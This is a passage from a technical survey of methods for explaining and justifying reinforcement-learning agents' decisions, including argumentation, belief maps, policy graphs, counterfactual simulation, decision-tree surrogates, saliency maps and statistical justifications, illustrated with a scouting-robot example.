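Correcting the miss rate is the only single correction that justifies the advice, so the shortest justification is "my sensor misses 30% of dangerous buildings, not 5%". But the advice would look wrong again if the teammate later learned the true rate of false alarms. Correcting both the miss rate and the initial estimate makes the explanation longer, but the advice would still look right after the teammate learned that rate. A designer has to choose between the shortest explanation and one that further true information won't overturn.

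The robot also needs to know what the teammate believes, and it may have to guess or ask. The method assumes the robot's model is correct. If dust makes the sensor miss 60% of dangerous buildings and the teammate suspects this, a robot that still uses the old figure of 30% will wrongly "correct" the teammate. The corrections also have to come from the robot's actual model. Telling the teammate that an injury counts as 100 would make gear look like the right choice too, but the robot would be lying, because its model uses a different number.

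### Justification by principle

An agent's goals can conflict, and it may have to justify putting one above another. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot that looks after an elderly person. It can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, engage a patient who hasn't moved for some time, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to a waiting position. In each situation, a decision tree scores every action on seven duties, with a positive score if the action satisfies the duty and a negative score if it violates it.

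In the worked example, the battery is full and the patient has refused medication after a reminder. Reminding and engaging the patient satisfy no duty here, which rules them out. The other four actions differ on four duties:

| Action | Stay ready for use | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
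| Wait | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot compares actions using a principle rather than by adding up these scores. A learning program derived the principle from ethicists' judgments about which of two actions was preferable in a set of cases. The principle has ten clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference in score for every duty. One action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. Under one clause, for example, an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 higher on minimising harm and isn't too much worse on certain other duties. Warning scores 2 higher than charging on minimising harm, so it is preferable under this clause.

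Liao and colleagues turn these comparisons into arguments. Each action has an argument in its favour, which assumes that the action's ethical consequences are acceptable. An argument based on a better action can attack that assumption. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if other accepted arguments defeat its attackers. The argument for warning stands because nothing attacks it. The argument for notifying the overseer fails because the only difference between notifying and warning is that notifying violates the patient's autonomy more. Arguments based on warning, notifying and waiting attack the argument for charging.

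The robot can therefore explain that it warned the patient because minimising harm outweighed violating the other two duties, and that it didn't charge because minimising harm mattered more than staying ready. The duty to do good doesn't affect the choice between warning and charging, since both actions violate it equally.

The same approach can justify the robot's view of the situation. Suppose its sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged. Under one rule, a low battery can't be full. Under another, a full battery can't be low if it is working normally. Given a further report that the battery is abnormal, the second rule no longer applies, so the robot accepts that the battery is low.

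Liao and colleagues prove that an action is justified in this sense if and only if the agent's own ranking could put it first. The explanation is therefore faithful, but calling an action "justified" adds no independent check. If the decision tree gave charging the wrong score for harm, the argument for charging might still stand. The principle rests on the ethicists' judgments, but Liao and colleagues leave linking it to the original cases for future work. Until then, if a patient asks why harm outranks autonomy, the agent can cite the clause but not the cases behind it, much as Swartout's digitalis program could once report its rules but not the medical reasons for them.

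### What a Q-value leaves out

A Q-learner has estimates of future reward but no goal tree. Yau and colleagues argue that nobody can work out from these estimates alone which outcome the agent was aiming for. In their example, an agent chooses between two branches, each leading to a second choice between rewards of 2 and 1, without discounting. Both first moves have a value of 2, so nobody can tell from the value of the starting point which of the two best endings the agent expects to reach. According to their theorem, if a Markov decision process has more than one optimal policy, the intended outcome can't be recovered after training.

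The proof supports a narrower conclusion than Yau and colleagues' claim that no method applied after training could produce such explanations. Someone with a model of the environment as well as the Q-values could follow the highest-valued moves to the final outcome. But this would show what will happen now, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect during training.

To capture those expectations, Yau and colleagues train a second table alongside Q. They call it a *belief map*, although it has nothing to do with the belief state of a POMDP. For each situation and action, the map H records how often the agent expects to pass through every other situation and action afterwards, with later visits discounted. The update mirrors Q-learning:

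H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1(s, a) + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a))

Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current situation and action and zeros elsewhere, and a\* is the action with the highest Q in the next situation s′. If both tables start at zero and each reward depends only on the situation and action, multiplying every entry of H by its reward and adding the results always gives exactly Q. This method splits Q by future event, whereas reward decomposition splits it by type of reward. Designers can combine the two.

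A map like this would expose the error in the Q-learning version of the scouting robot after four lucky entries raised its value for going in without gear from −1.5 to −0.98. With an injury penalty of 20, the map would show expected injuries falling from 0.075 to 0.049, and a technician could compare this 4.9% chance of injury with the correct 7.7%.

Yau and colleagues found a similar error in blackjack. An agent trained on a small, fixed set of past experience stopped taking cards too early, and its map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust. In a task where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, the maps for the two best actions showed two different, equally good routes, which is the ambiguity described in the theorem.

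The exact match between H and Q doesn't hold for neural networks, partly because they start from random values. Yau and colleagues warn that without that match, people could attribute the wrong intention to an agent and "correct" behaviour that was fine, or hold the wrong party accountable. The map also grows quickly. The taxi task has only 500 situations and six actions, but a full map would have nine million entries. Designers also have to decide to keep a map before they train the agent.

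### Inferring goals from logs

People often have to explain an agent that they can only watch. For this case, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, developed a method that needs no access to the agent's code, rewards or training:

1. Record the agent at work.
2. Describe each recorded situation with a few simple facts, such as "holding an onion" or "the pot is empty".
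3. Count how often the agent takes each action in each situation and what happens next. The situations become the nodes of a graph, and the transitions between them become edges with probabilities.
4. Guess what the agent might want. A *desire* consists of an action and the situations in which the agent would want to perform it, such as handing over soup at the serving counter.
5. For every node, calculate the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire. This probability is the agent's *intention*.

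For a situation s where the agent can't fulfil the desire immediately, the intention is

I(s) = Σ P(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) I(s′)

The sum runs over every action a and next situation s′, so the calculation works backwards from the desired situations. The user also sets a *commitment threshold*, such as 50%, and ignores any intention below it. With a low threshold, the user can explain more of the agent's behaviour but will attribute more intentions to the agent that it won't fulfil.

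The agent can then use the graph to answer three questions. For "What do you intend to do?", it lists every intention above the threshold. For "How?", it gives a likely path to the desired situation. For "Why this action?", it reports how much the action is expected to raise an intention.

That last answer is odd because it measures an action against the agent's own habits. Suppose the scouting robot's policy network advises gear 97% of the time after one clear scan, and an observer guesses that the robot wants its teammate to leave the building unharmed. The intention is 99.8%, and advising gear raises it only slightly, to 100%. For a planner that always advises gear, the increase is zero. Comparing gear with no gear, which has a 92.3% chance of a safe exit, would be much more informative. But if the robot has never advised against gear in this situation, the log has no data for that comparison.

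Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup. They built graphs from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps and guessed that the agents wanted to start a pot, add onions to it and serve soup. With a threshold of 50%, one agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time and a 91% probability of fulfilling it. In another kitchen, agents that specialised in delivering soup had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game.

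A shorter paper, *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025), examines a single decision. An agent stood in front of a finished pot holding a dish, yet its intention to serve the soup was only 50.5%. Its partner was near the dishes and might have been about to take one. The partner tended to get stuck and stop cooking when it held a dish but couldn't collect any soup. The agent therefore left the soup to its partner almost half the time.

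The graph also helps people find behaviour that their guesses don't explain. In one episode, an agent had no attributed intention for about 80 steps because its partner hadn't passed it a plate. Later it reached a situation that wasn't in the graph and kept switching between turning around and interacting with an onion on a counter.

### Questioning a simulator

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that looks for reasons by changing events and running them again. AXIS gives a language model access to a simulator of the agents and their surroundings. When a user asks why a self-driving car changed lanes, the model can remove another vehicle, add one, make a vehicle behave differently from a chosen moment, or query the simulator about what a vehicle was doing. After each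 result, it drafts an explanation and chooses another test, for up to ten rounds.

In one scenario, the self-driving car moved left after another car cut in front of it and slowed to turn right. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 answered that the other car had created space by moving ahead. With AXIS, it correctly answered that the self-driving car had moved to avoid being slowed down.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 on ten driving scenarios. Another model, Claude 3.5, scored the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one written by experts. It also used the explanations to predict the car's goal and next action. Each cell shows the result without AXIS, then with it.

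| Model | Correctness (1–5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

AXIS made all five models' explanations more correct, and for four of them it helped the judge predict the goal. Predictions of the next action improved for two models and got worse for three. With no explanation, the judge predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions correctly, so the explanations models wrote without AXIS often didn't help.

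The comparison gives AXIS an advantage because Gyevnár and colleagues scored its best explanation from all the rounds, while a model without the simulator answered once. Many of the differences are also small compared with their margins of error. No people took part, and the judge sometimes marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances, which human readers might not want.

AXIS performed poorly when another driver behaved irrationally or when a building hid a vehicle. The models seemed to assume that everyone obeyed the rules of the road, so they never tested what would happen if someone didn't. Newer models may do better.

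### Does an attributed goal explain the behaviour?

A goal that an observer attributes to an agent may fit its behaviour without having caused it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge this danger and accept that some agents may have no explicit intentions. They reply, much as Zerilli does in defending belief-and-desire explanations, that people attribute goals to one another all the time and that the practice should be judged by whether it is useful, reliable and easy to understand. Their method improves on guesswork because it tests each guess against thousands of recorded steps and reports how often the prediction comes true.

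But an attributed intention can predict an outcome without identifying its cause. One agent in the Overcooked tests chose its actions at random, yet its attributed intentions looked highly reliable because it occasionally reached situations where almost any sequence of moves would fulfill a desire. The rarity of these intentions was a warning sign here, as they appeared in fewer than 0.1% of situations in one kitchen.

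There would be no such warning if the outcome were more common. If the scouting robot always advised against gear to save time, its teammates would still leave unharmed 92.3% of the time after one clear scan, because most of these buildings are safe. A policy graph would therefore attribute to the robot a strong intention to keep people safe.

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, traces this problem to the definition of intention, which combines how much the agent wants an outcome with how easy it is to achieve. Montese proposes comparing the intention with a *potential intention*, the highest probability of fulfilling the desire that the agent could achieve if it chose every action for that purpose. The scouting robot's potential intention is 100%, because gear protects completely. The careless robot's intention is only 92.3%, so it isn't doing all it can for safety.

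Montese also points out that existing methods tend to assume a single goal or several independent ones. A self-driving car that brakes while changing lanes may have been pursuing both the lane change and safety until another vehicle forced it to choose. The explanation "I wanted to avoid a collision" is then true, but it leaves out that the car prioritized safety over the lane change.

Potential intention still can't distinguish two agents that behave identically for different reasons. If every mission allows one scan, the scouting planner and the robot whose company's lawyers insist on gear will both advise gear every time, so their logs will be the same and both will have an intention of 100% to keep the teammate unharmed. An engineer can tell them apart with a causal test. If the engineer lowers the penalty for an injury from 20 to 10, only the planner will change its advice after a clear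 scan.

AXIS makes changes of this kind to the surrounding traffic, but its answers depend on how the simulated agents choose their actions. A change can reveal a cause if the simulator runs the agent's real decision procedure, but an imitation learned from the same logs could fail to distinguish the planner from the lawyers' robot.

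## Conditions on observations as justification

An agent can also justify an action by stating when it takes that action. On missions with two scans, the scouting robot could tell its teammate, "I advise gear unless two scans have come back clear." This rule follows from the robot's beliefs. Two clear scans lower the chance of danger to 2.7%, below the 5% threshold, while any other pair of results leaves it well above the threshold. The teammate can apply the rule without knowing these numbers.

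The rule stops working if the robot scans more often. After one alarm and two clear scans, the chance of danger is still 16.3%, so the robot would advise gear. It takes four clear scans to outweigh one alarm.

### Sufficient, necessary and counterfactual conditions

A condition is *sufficient* for an action if the agent takes the action whenever the condition holds. It is *necessary* if the agent never takes the action without it. On missions with two scans:

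- An alarm on the first scan is sufficient for gear but not necessary, because an alarm on the second scan has the same effect.
- A clear first scan is necessary for the robot to advise against gear but not sufficient, because the second scan must be clear too.
- Two clear scans are both necessary and sufficient for the robot to advise against gear.

A teammate who knows only that the agent advises gear after an alarm on the first scan can't predict its advice after a clear first scan. To predict the advice in every case, they need a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

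A *counterfactual condition* is the smallest change to the actual situation that would have altered the action. If the first scan raised an alarm and the second was clear, the robot can answer, "If the first scan had been clear, I would have advised against gear." This answer applies the causal test for a reason and specifies the decisive change.

On a mission with only one scan, the result makes no difference to the advice, so the change has to be somewhere else. After one clear scan, any of these changes would reverse the advice:

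| What changes | Actual figure | Robot advises against gear below |
|---|---|---|
| Initial chance of danger | 20% | 13.6% |
| Sensor's miss rate | 30% | 18.9% |
| Penalty for an injury | 20 | 13 |

The initial chance of danger needs the smallest proportional change, but a designer could measure the size of a change differently or consider who is asking. For example, a teammate with new information about the building can use the first row, while the second is more useful to someone buying sensors.

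### What a rule predicts and what it leaves out

The robot whose designer mistyped the penalty for an injury as 2 advises gear only when the chance of danger is above 50%. On missions with two scans, it could truthfully tell its teammate, "I advise gear only if both scans raise an alarm." This rule is as clear as the correct robot's and predicts the advice just as well. But at the 23% of buildings where the scans disagree, the robot sends its teammate in without gear even though the chance of danger is 36.8%.

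A rule can therefore be accurate and faithful without supporting the decision. To justify the advice, the correct robot also has to state that two clear scans bring the danger below 5% and explain why 5% is the right threshold.

Even without those reasons, someone who knows the task can spot a bad policy from its rule. A technician who knows that the sensor misses 30% of dangerous buildings will see that it raises two alarms at only 49% of them, and that waiting for both is reckless. The technician could not spot this problem from the mistyped robot's value estimates, such as −0.15 without gear and −1 with it after a clear scan.

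### Finding a rule in recorded behaviour

The planner can derive its rule from its own numbers. For other agents, engineers have to find a rule that fits the behaviour. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed a system that lets robots answer questions such as "When do you do X?" It relies on named *predicates*, which are yes-or-no statements about a situation that people can understand. The method has five steps:

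1. Observe the robot and build a model of which action it takes in each state and what happens next.
2. Collect the states where it chooses X.
3. Evaluate every predicate in each state, which turns the state into a row of yes and no answers.
4. Find a short logical formula that covers the rows for X and excludes the others.
5. Insert the predicates' phrases into a sentence template.

For the scouting robot, the predicates could be "the first scan raised an alarm" and "the second scan raised an alarm". The robot advises gear in three of the four possible rows: yes–yes, yes–no and no–yes. When the first answer is yes, the second makes no difference, so yes–yes and yes–no merge into "the first scan raised an alarm". In the same way, yes–yes and no–yes merge into "the second scan raised an alarm". The robot can then answer, "I advise gear when the first or the second scan has raised an alarm."

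Hayes and Shah applied their system to hand-written controllers and to agents trained with tabular and deep reinforcement learning. They also wanted it to help non-experts diagnose faults.

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, note that the time the merging step takes grows exponentially with the number of predicates. Twenty predicates allow more than a million rows. The method also produces no explanation if the agent takes the same action in every state, as the scouting robot does on missions with one scan.

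Another problem is that the same condition can appear under different actions if the predicates leave out something that matters. For example, if the only predicate is "the latest scan was clear", it applies to 78% of buildings on missions with two scans. The robot advises gear at 15% of these, because the first scan raised an alarm, and advises against it at the rest.

Terra and colleagues instead cluster similar states and report only the conditions that occur often, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of predicates. They then turn the explanation back into rules and use those rules to select actions. If a condition appears under several actions, the rules can select the most frequent one. When the condition is "the latest scan was clear", the selected action is to go in without gear, even if an earlier alarm has left a 36.8% chance of danger. An engineer who compared the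 rules' choices with the robot's would notice this problem, but someone who read only the explanation might not.

The system uses a language model to translate a user's question into a database query, and templates to write the answer. Terra and colleagues chose templates because three language models, when asked to describe the data directly, left out some of it and made mistakes in presenting the rest. On some tasks, the extracted rules performed well enough to replace the original agent.

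The policy graphs that researchers use to infer an agent's intentions also build on Hayes and Shah's work. Gimenez-Abalos (2024), in *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour*, describes turning such a graph into an agent and comparing its performance with the original's. Gimenez-Abalos concludes that if the two perform equally well, the graph must capture the same processes. But agents can perform equally well for different reasons, as the planner and the robot whose company's lawyers insist on gear do on missions with one scan. A large gap in performance is more informative because it shows that the graph is missing something important. In follow-up work, for example, explanations became less reliable when the graph lacked information that the agent needed to cooperate with a human.

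### Copying a network into a decision tree

Saulières counts 34 works that explain a policy by fitting a surrogate, half of which use decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the situation, such as whether the first scan raised an alarm, until it reaches an action. The results of these tests together form a sufficient condition for that action.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that trains a tree to imitate a neural network:

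1. Let the network act, and record each situation with the action it chooses.
2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Let the tree act, and record the situations it reaches with the action the network would have chosen in each.
4. Add these records to the earlier ones, train a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

Step 3 is necessary because a tree that makes a small mistake may end up in situations the network never encountered. An earlier method, DAGGER, also works this way, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that it ignores the network's Q-values. VIPER uses them to give each situation s a weight:

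w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of the action the network chooses, and the minimum is the value of the worst action. The tree's training data therefore contains more examples of situations where a mistake would greatly reduce the expected reward.

On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to achieve a perfect score, while DAGGER needed 7,967. Even 769 nodes are hard for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always extract the rule behind one of VIPER's decisions, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. To control a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes that still scored slightly lower than the network.

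Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees because engineers can prove how they will behave. In a simplified version of Pong, they extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. A formal check then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers fixed this by adding a rule to the tree, or by making the paddle slightly longer, and proved that the repaired player never loses.

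The original network didn't have this flaw, so anyone who used the first tree to explain the network would have attributed to it a mistake it didn't make. This problem disappears if the tree replaces the network, because the tree's rules then describe the agent that makes the decisions.

### When 95% agreement is not enough

The *fidelity* of a surrogate is how closely it matches the original policy. A common measure is the share of situations in which the two choose the same action, but this share can be high even if they choose different actions in the situations that matter most.

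Suppose the scouting robot moves to a district where only 6% of buildings are dangerous, and scans each building three times. It now advises gear after two or three alarms. An engineer fits a surrogate that produces a simpler rule, "I advise gear only if all three scans raise an alarm." In 10,000 buildings, the results would be:

| Alarms | Buildings | Dangerous buildings | Robot's advice | Surrogate's advice |
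|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,869 | 16 | No gear | No gear |
| One | 2,398 | 113 | No gear | No gear |
| Two | 518 | 265 | Gear | No gear |
| Three | 215 | 206 | Gear | Gear |

The surrogate agrees with the robot at 95% of buildings, but it gives the wrong answer at 518 (71%) of the 733 buildings where the robot advises gear. Over half of those 518 are dangerous. If the teammate followed the surrogate's rule instead of the robot's advice, injuries would rise from 129 to 394.

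The training data affects how likely this error is. *ReShap* (2026) trains surrogates on every situation the policy visits, to keep them close to its actual behaviour. Buildings with two alarms would then make up only 5% of the data.

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) groups the visited situations into clusters and samples each equally often, so that the most common situations don't dominate. If each row of the table formed a cluster, buildings with two alarms would make up 25% of the data. With VIPER's weights, they would make up 31%, because going in without gear after two alarms has an expected loss 9.2 higher than going in with it.

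Bastani and colleagues prove that simple agreement can rank surrogates in the wrong order. Their example has 30 steps and a maximum reward of 30. One surrogate disagrees with the best policy on a single step but earns nothing, because that step is the turn towards the reward. Another disagrees on 29 steps and earns more than 29. The second surrogate would be a good replacement for the best policy but a poor explanation of it, since it almost never takes the same action.

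Lopez-Miguel and colleagues therefore measure fidelity separately from how well the surrogate performs the task and how many parameters it has. On nine control tasks, their method outperformed existing ones on these measures. It produces rules for agents whose actions are quantities, such as how hard to accelerate, and each condition can combine several features. For the scouting robot in the original district, one such condition covers any number of scans:

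clear scans > 1.42 + 1.77 × alarms

The robot advises against gear whenever this condition holds. An ordinary decision tree that tests one count at a time would need a separate branch for each number of alarms, but its branches would be easier to put into words.

### Grouping situations into a graph

A rule for one action doesn't tell the listener what the agent will do next. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, summarise a whole policy as an *abstract policy graph*. Each node is a group of situations that the agent treats alike, and each edge gives the probability of moving from one group to another. The method builds the graph as follows:

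1. Sort the recorded situations by the action the agent takes.
2. Within each group, calculate how much every yes-or-no feature matters. This depends on how far the average value estimate differs between situations with the feature and those without it.
3. Split the group that contains the most important feature into situations with and without that feature.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no feature matters much in any group.
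5. Count how often the agent moves from each group to the others.

Among situations where the agent takes the same action, the features used for the splits give "if and only if" conditions for belonging to a group. For a single decision, they show which observed features would have to change for the agent to treat the situation differently.

Topin and Veloso tested the method in a simulated workshop where an agent makes items out of other items. In one graph, the agent made item 1 whenever it had items 2 and 3, which were the correct ingredients. In workshops with 15 items, the researchers could calculate which features mattered. The method correctly classified over 93% of features as important or unimportant with data from 10% of situations, and 98.7% with data from 80%.

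The graphs also stayed small as the number of possible situations grew from 32 to more than a billion. But the workshop suits this method well, because many of its situations call for the same action.

A weakness of the method is that its conditions distinguish situations with different values, and these aren't always the conditions that distinguish one action from another. On the scouting robot's missions with two scans, for example, every building where it advises gear has a value of −1. No feature changes the value within that group, so the method never splits it. The graph would contain a single node for gear, with no mention of alarms.

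### Thresholds on beliefs

Some planners compute each action as they go and never produce a complete policy. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2020) fits rules to the records of such a planner, which chooses actions by simulating many possible futures. An expert writes a rule with blanks, such as "move fast if the probability that the path is clear is at least x", and can set limits on x. A solver fills in the blanks so that the rule matches as many recorded decisions as possible.

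In the textbook problem with a tiger behind one of two doors, this produced a rule to listen while the probability that a door is safe is at most about 0.85, and to open that door once the probability is at least about 0.97. The rule doesn't cover probabilities between these figures because none appeared in the records. The scouting robot's records have a similar gap. With one or two scans, it advises against gear at a 2.7% chance of danger and for it at 7.7%, so nobody can tell from its behaviour alone that the threshold is 5% rather than another figure in that range.

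Decisions that break the rule can be as informative as the rule itself. In another test, a robot had to follow a path quickly without colliding with anything. Each part of the path could be clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, and the robot had to infer which from its sensors. The fitted rule was to move at full speed if at least one of these conditions held:

- The probability of a clear path was at least 0.910.
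- The probability of heavy obstruction was at most 0.013.
- The probability of a clear path was at least 0.838 and that of light obstruction at least 0.132.

This rule failed to match 33 of 3,500 decisions. The method measured how far the robot's belief in each case was from one that would satisfy the rule. In 29 cases the distance was small, which suggests the rule was slightly too simple. The method flagged the other four as unexpected. In one of these, the robot moved at full speed when it considered all three levels of obstruction about equally likely.

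The planner was at fault here, because Mazzi and colleagues had deliberately set one of its parameters too low. When an agent's decision doesn't match a rule, either could be wrong, so someone has to inspect the decision or compare it with a known solution. The researchers could calculate the correct policy for the tiger problem, and their method found the planner's mistakes much more reliably than a standard anomaly detection algorithm. However, that algorithm didn't have the expert's rule to work from, and an expert with wrong expectations could cause the method to flag good decisions.

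### Highlighted inputs

Saliency maps show which parts of an input matter most, but unlike rules, they don't show what would have to change or which action would follow. If a map highlighted the scouting robot's second scan, the teammate wouldn't know whether a clear scan counts for or against gear.

A map can also miss inputs that matter. When both scans raise an alarm, either alarm alone is enough for the gear advice, so a method that changes one scan at a time would highlight neither. *Shapley values*, which ReShap calculates alongside its surrogates, address this by averaging a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features. With two clear scans as the baseline, each alarm would get half the credit for the advice, but the teammate still wouldn't have a rule to apply.

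People often draw conclusions from saliency maps that the maps don't support. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used these maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation for what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further evidence. Some would be difficult to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

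Atrey and colleagues then tested three plausible claims about agents playing Atari games. Most saliency methods blur or cover parts of the image, which can produce pictures that never occur in the game. The researchers instead changed the game itself, by moving objects or altering the score, and checked whether the saliency maps and the agent's behaviour changed as the claims implied.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a tunnel through the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. But the highlight weakened when the researchers moved the bricks to the left and strengthened when they moved them to the right. It depended on the tunnel's position, so it wasn't good evidence that the agent recognised tunnels in general.

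In Amidar, the player walks around a board while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character, which might suggest that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers fixed the score, made it count down, repeatedly reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse in every case, so the score influenced its behaviour. But the maps barely changed, and they were of little use for predicting how much worse the agent would do.

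The last claim, that the Amidar agent watched for nearby enemies, was based on enemies seeming to become highlighted as they approached. Measurements over 1,000 frames didn't support this impression. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the highlighting hardly changed, and the effect wasn't significant for any of the five enemies.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. Their experiments show that a convincing map can be misleading, and that altering the game is a practical way to check. The experiments covered only two games and one type of agent, so they don't show that claims based on these maps are usually wrong.

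Methods that score the importance of features are also difficult to compare. Terra and colleagues note that researchers have proposed many measures of these methods' quality, some with similar names but very different formulas. Simulations such as Topin and Veloso's workshop avoid part of this problem because researchers can calculate which features matter and count a method's mistakes.

A *counterfactual state* is a situation similar to the one the agent faced, but in which it would act differently. It shows what could change the agent's decision, while a highlighted input shows only which parts of the situation mattered. Atrey and colleagues mention 2019 work by Olson and others that uses a neural network to generate such states for Atari agents. Saulières notes that counterfactual explanations are still under-represented in reinforcement learning research.

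A generated state should also be one that could occur. The scouting robot might truthfully report that it would have advised against gear if its estimated chance of danger had been 4%, but with its actual briefing and sensor, no result from one or two scans would produce that estimate. "If a second scan had also been clear" describes a situation the teammate could encounter.

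## Statistics from past data and from policies as justification

An agent can also justify its advice with statistics from past cases. The scouting robot could tell its teammate, "Of 400 buildings that gave one clear scan, 31 were dangerous." Anyone with access to the records can check this figure without knowing the robot's beliefs, values or rules. But people use similar-sounding figures to make very different claims.

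### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose the robot's record of buildings with one clear scan has grown from 260 to 400, and that the teammate wore gear at all of them.

| What the claim is about | What the robot could say |
|---|---|
| The world | "Of 400 buildings that gave one clear scan, 31 were dangerous." |
| The agent | "I advised gear at those 400 buildings, and nobody got hurt." |
| The policy | "Advising gear after any single scan costs 1.00 per building on average. Advising it only after an alarm costs 1.42." |

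In the record, 7.75% of buildings are dangerous, but another 400 buildings would give a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The simplest formula gives 5.1% to 10.4%. Wilson's formula, which is more reliable for small counts, gives 5.5% to 10.8%. Both intervals lie just above the robot's 5% threshold, so the record supports gear.

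If 3 of 40 buildings were dangerous, the share would be almost the same, at 7.5%, but the Wilson interval would run from 2.6% to 19.9%. That interval is too wide to show whether gear is worth the delay. A teammate who hears only "about 7.5%" can't tell which of the two records the robot has.

The claim about the agent depends on what counts as success. If success means that nobody gets hurt, the robot has a perfect record, but a robot that advised gear even after ten clear scans would have one too. If success means that the gear turned out to be needed, the same 400 decisions have a success rate of 7.75%. Neither figure accounts for both the delay and the injuries.

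Out of 100 buildings, 22 raise an alarm and 78 give a clear scan, but 6 of those 78 are dangerous. A policy that advises gear only after an alarm therefore causes 22 delays and 6 injuries. If an injury counts as much as 20 delays, the total is equivalent to 22 + 6 × 20 = 142 delays, or 1.42 per building. Advising gear every time causes 100 delays, or 1.00 per building. Yet an agent could still defend the alarm policy by citing that it keeps 94% of teammates unharmed and spares 78% of them the delay.

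### Arguing from similar cases

*Case-based explanation* supports a recommendation with similar past cases. In *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes*, Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith combine it with arguments from a decision model. Their system advises University of Kentucky students who want a minor in computer science. Its case base holds 2,693 grades from 955 students in six courses.

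The model-based part compares the value of taking the recommended course and then a later course with the value of taking an alternative and then the same later course. This comparison can show the student which later courses the recommended course prepares them for best.

The case-based part looks for grades that go with success in the recommended course. In a worked example, that course is Program Design and Problem Solving:

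| Students who took the course | Number | Share with a good grade |
|---|---|---|
| All | 650 | 46% |
| Good grade in introductory programming | 200 | 65% |
| Good grade in Calculus II | 150 | 67% |

A student with good grades in both earlier subjects would read that each grade makes a good result in the new course "more likely". This may be true, but such students would probably do well in other courses too, so it isn't a reason to choose this one. The model-based part provides the comparison between courses.

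The system also keeps only the statistics that raise the chance of a good grade, so a student who did well in programming but badly in calculus would hear only about the programming grade. Dodson and colleagues openly describe the output as arguments meant to convince, and the system picks the most convincing facts it can find. Because the wording leaves out the numbers, the student can't tell a large difference among hundreds of students from a small one among a few dozen.

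Instead of pooling cases, an agent can show one or two that closely match the present one. Dodson and colleagues decided against this because their records didn't cover enough of the possible situations. Towers shows videos of an agent's past decisions in similar situations, and these explanations worked best in the Ms. Pacman experiment. A few matching cases can show what an action tends to lead to, but they can't establish how often that outcome occurs.

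### Counting the agent's own successes

Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, wanted robots to give people a more meaningful reason than a Q-value. Their robot remembers every action it takes during training. For each action in each situation, it divides the number of times the action was part of a successful attempt by the number of times it took the action at all:

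P(success) = successful uses / all uses

In the test, a simulated robot had to cross a floor of six rooms to reach a table. It could take a left or right route there, and leaving by a wrong door ended the attempt. After 50 attempts, the success rate calculated from the counts was 70% for going right and 48% for going left. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the robot could then say it went right because that had the highest probability of success.

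But the two routes are mirror images, so neither is safer. The robot had gained more experience on the right-hand route early in training. In a second experiment, where moves sometimes went astray, it favoured the left at first, and the figures were 69% for left and 51% for right. In both experiments, the figures for the two directions had converged by 300 attempts. The early figures accurately described the robot's past attempts, but a listener would probably think they described the routes.

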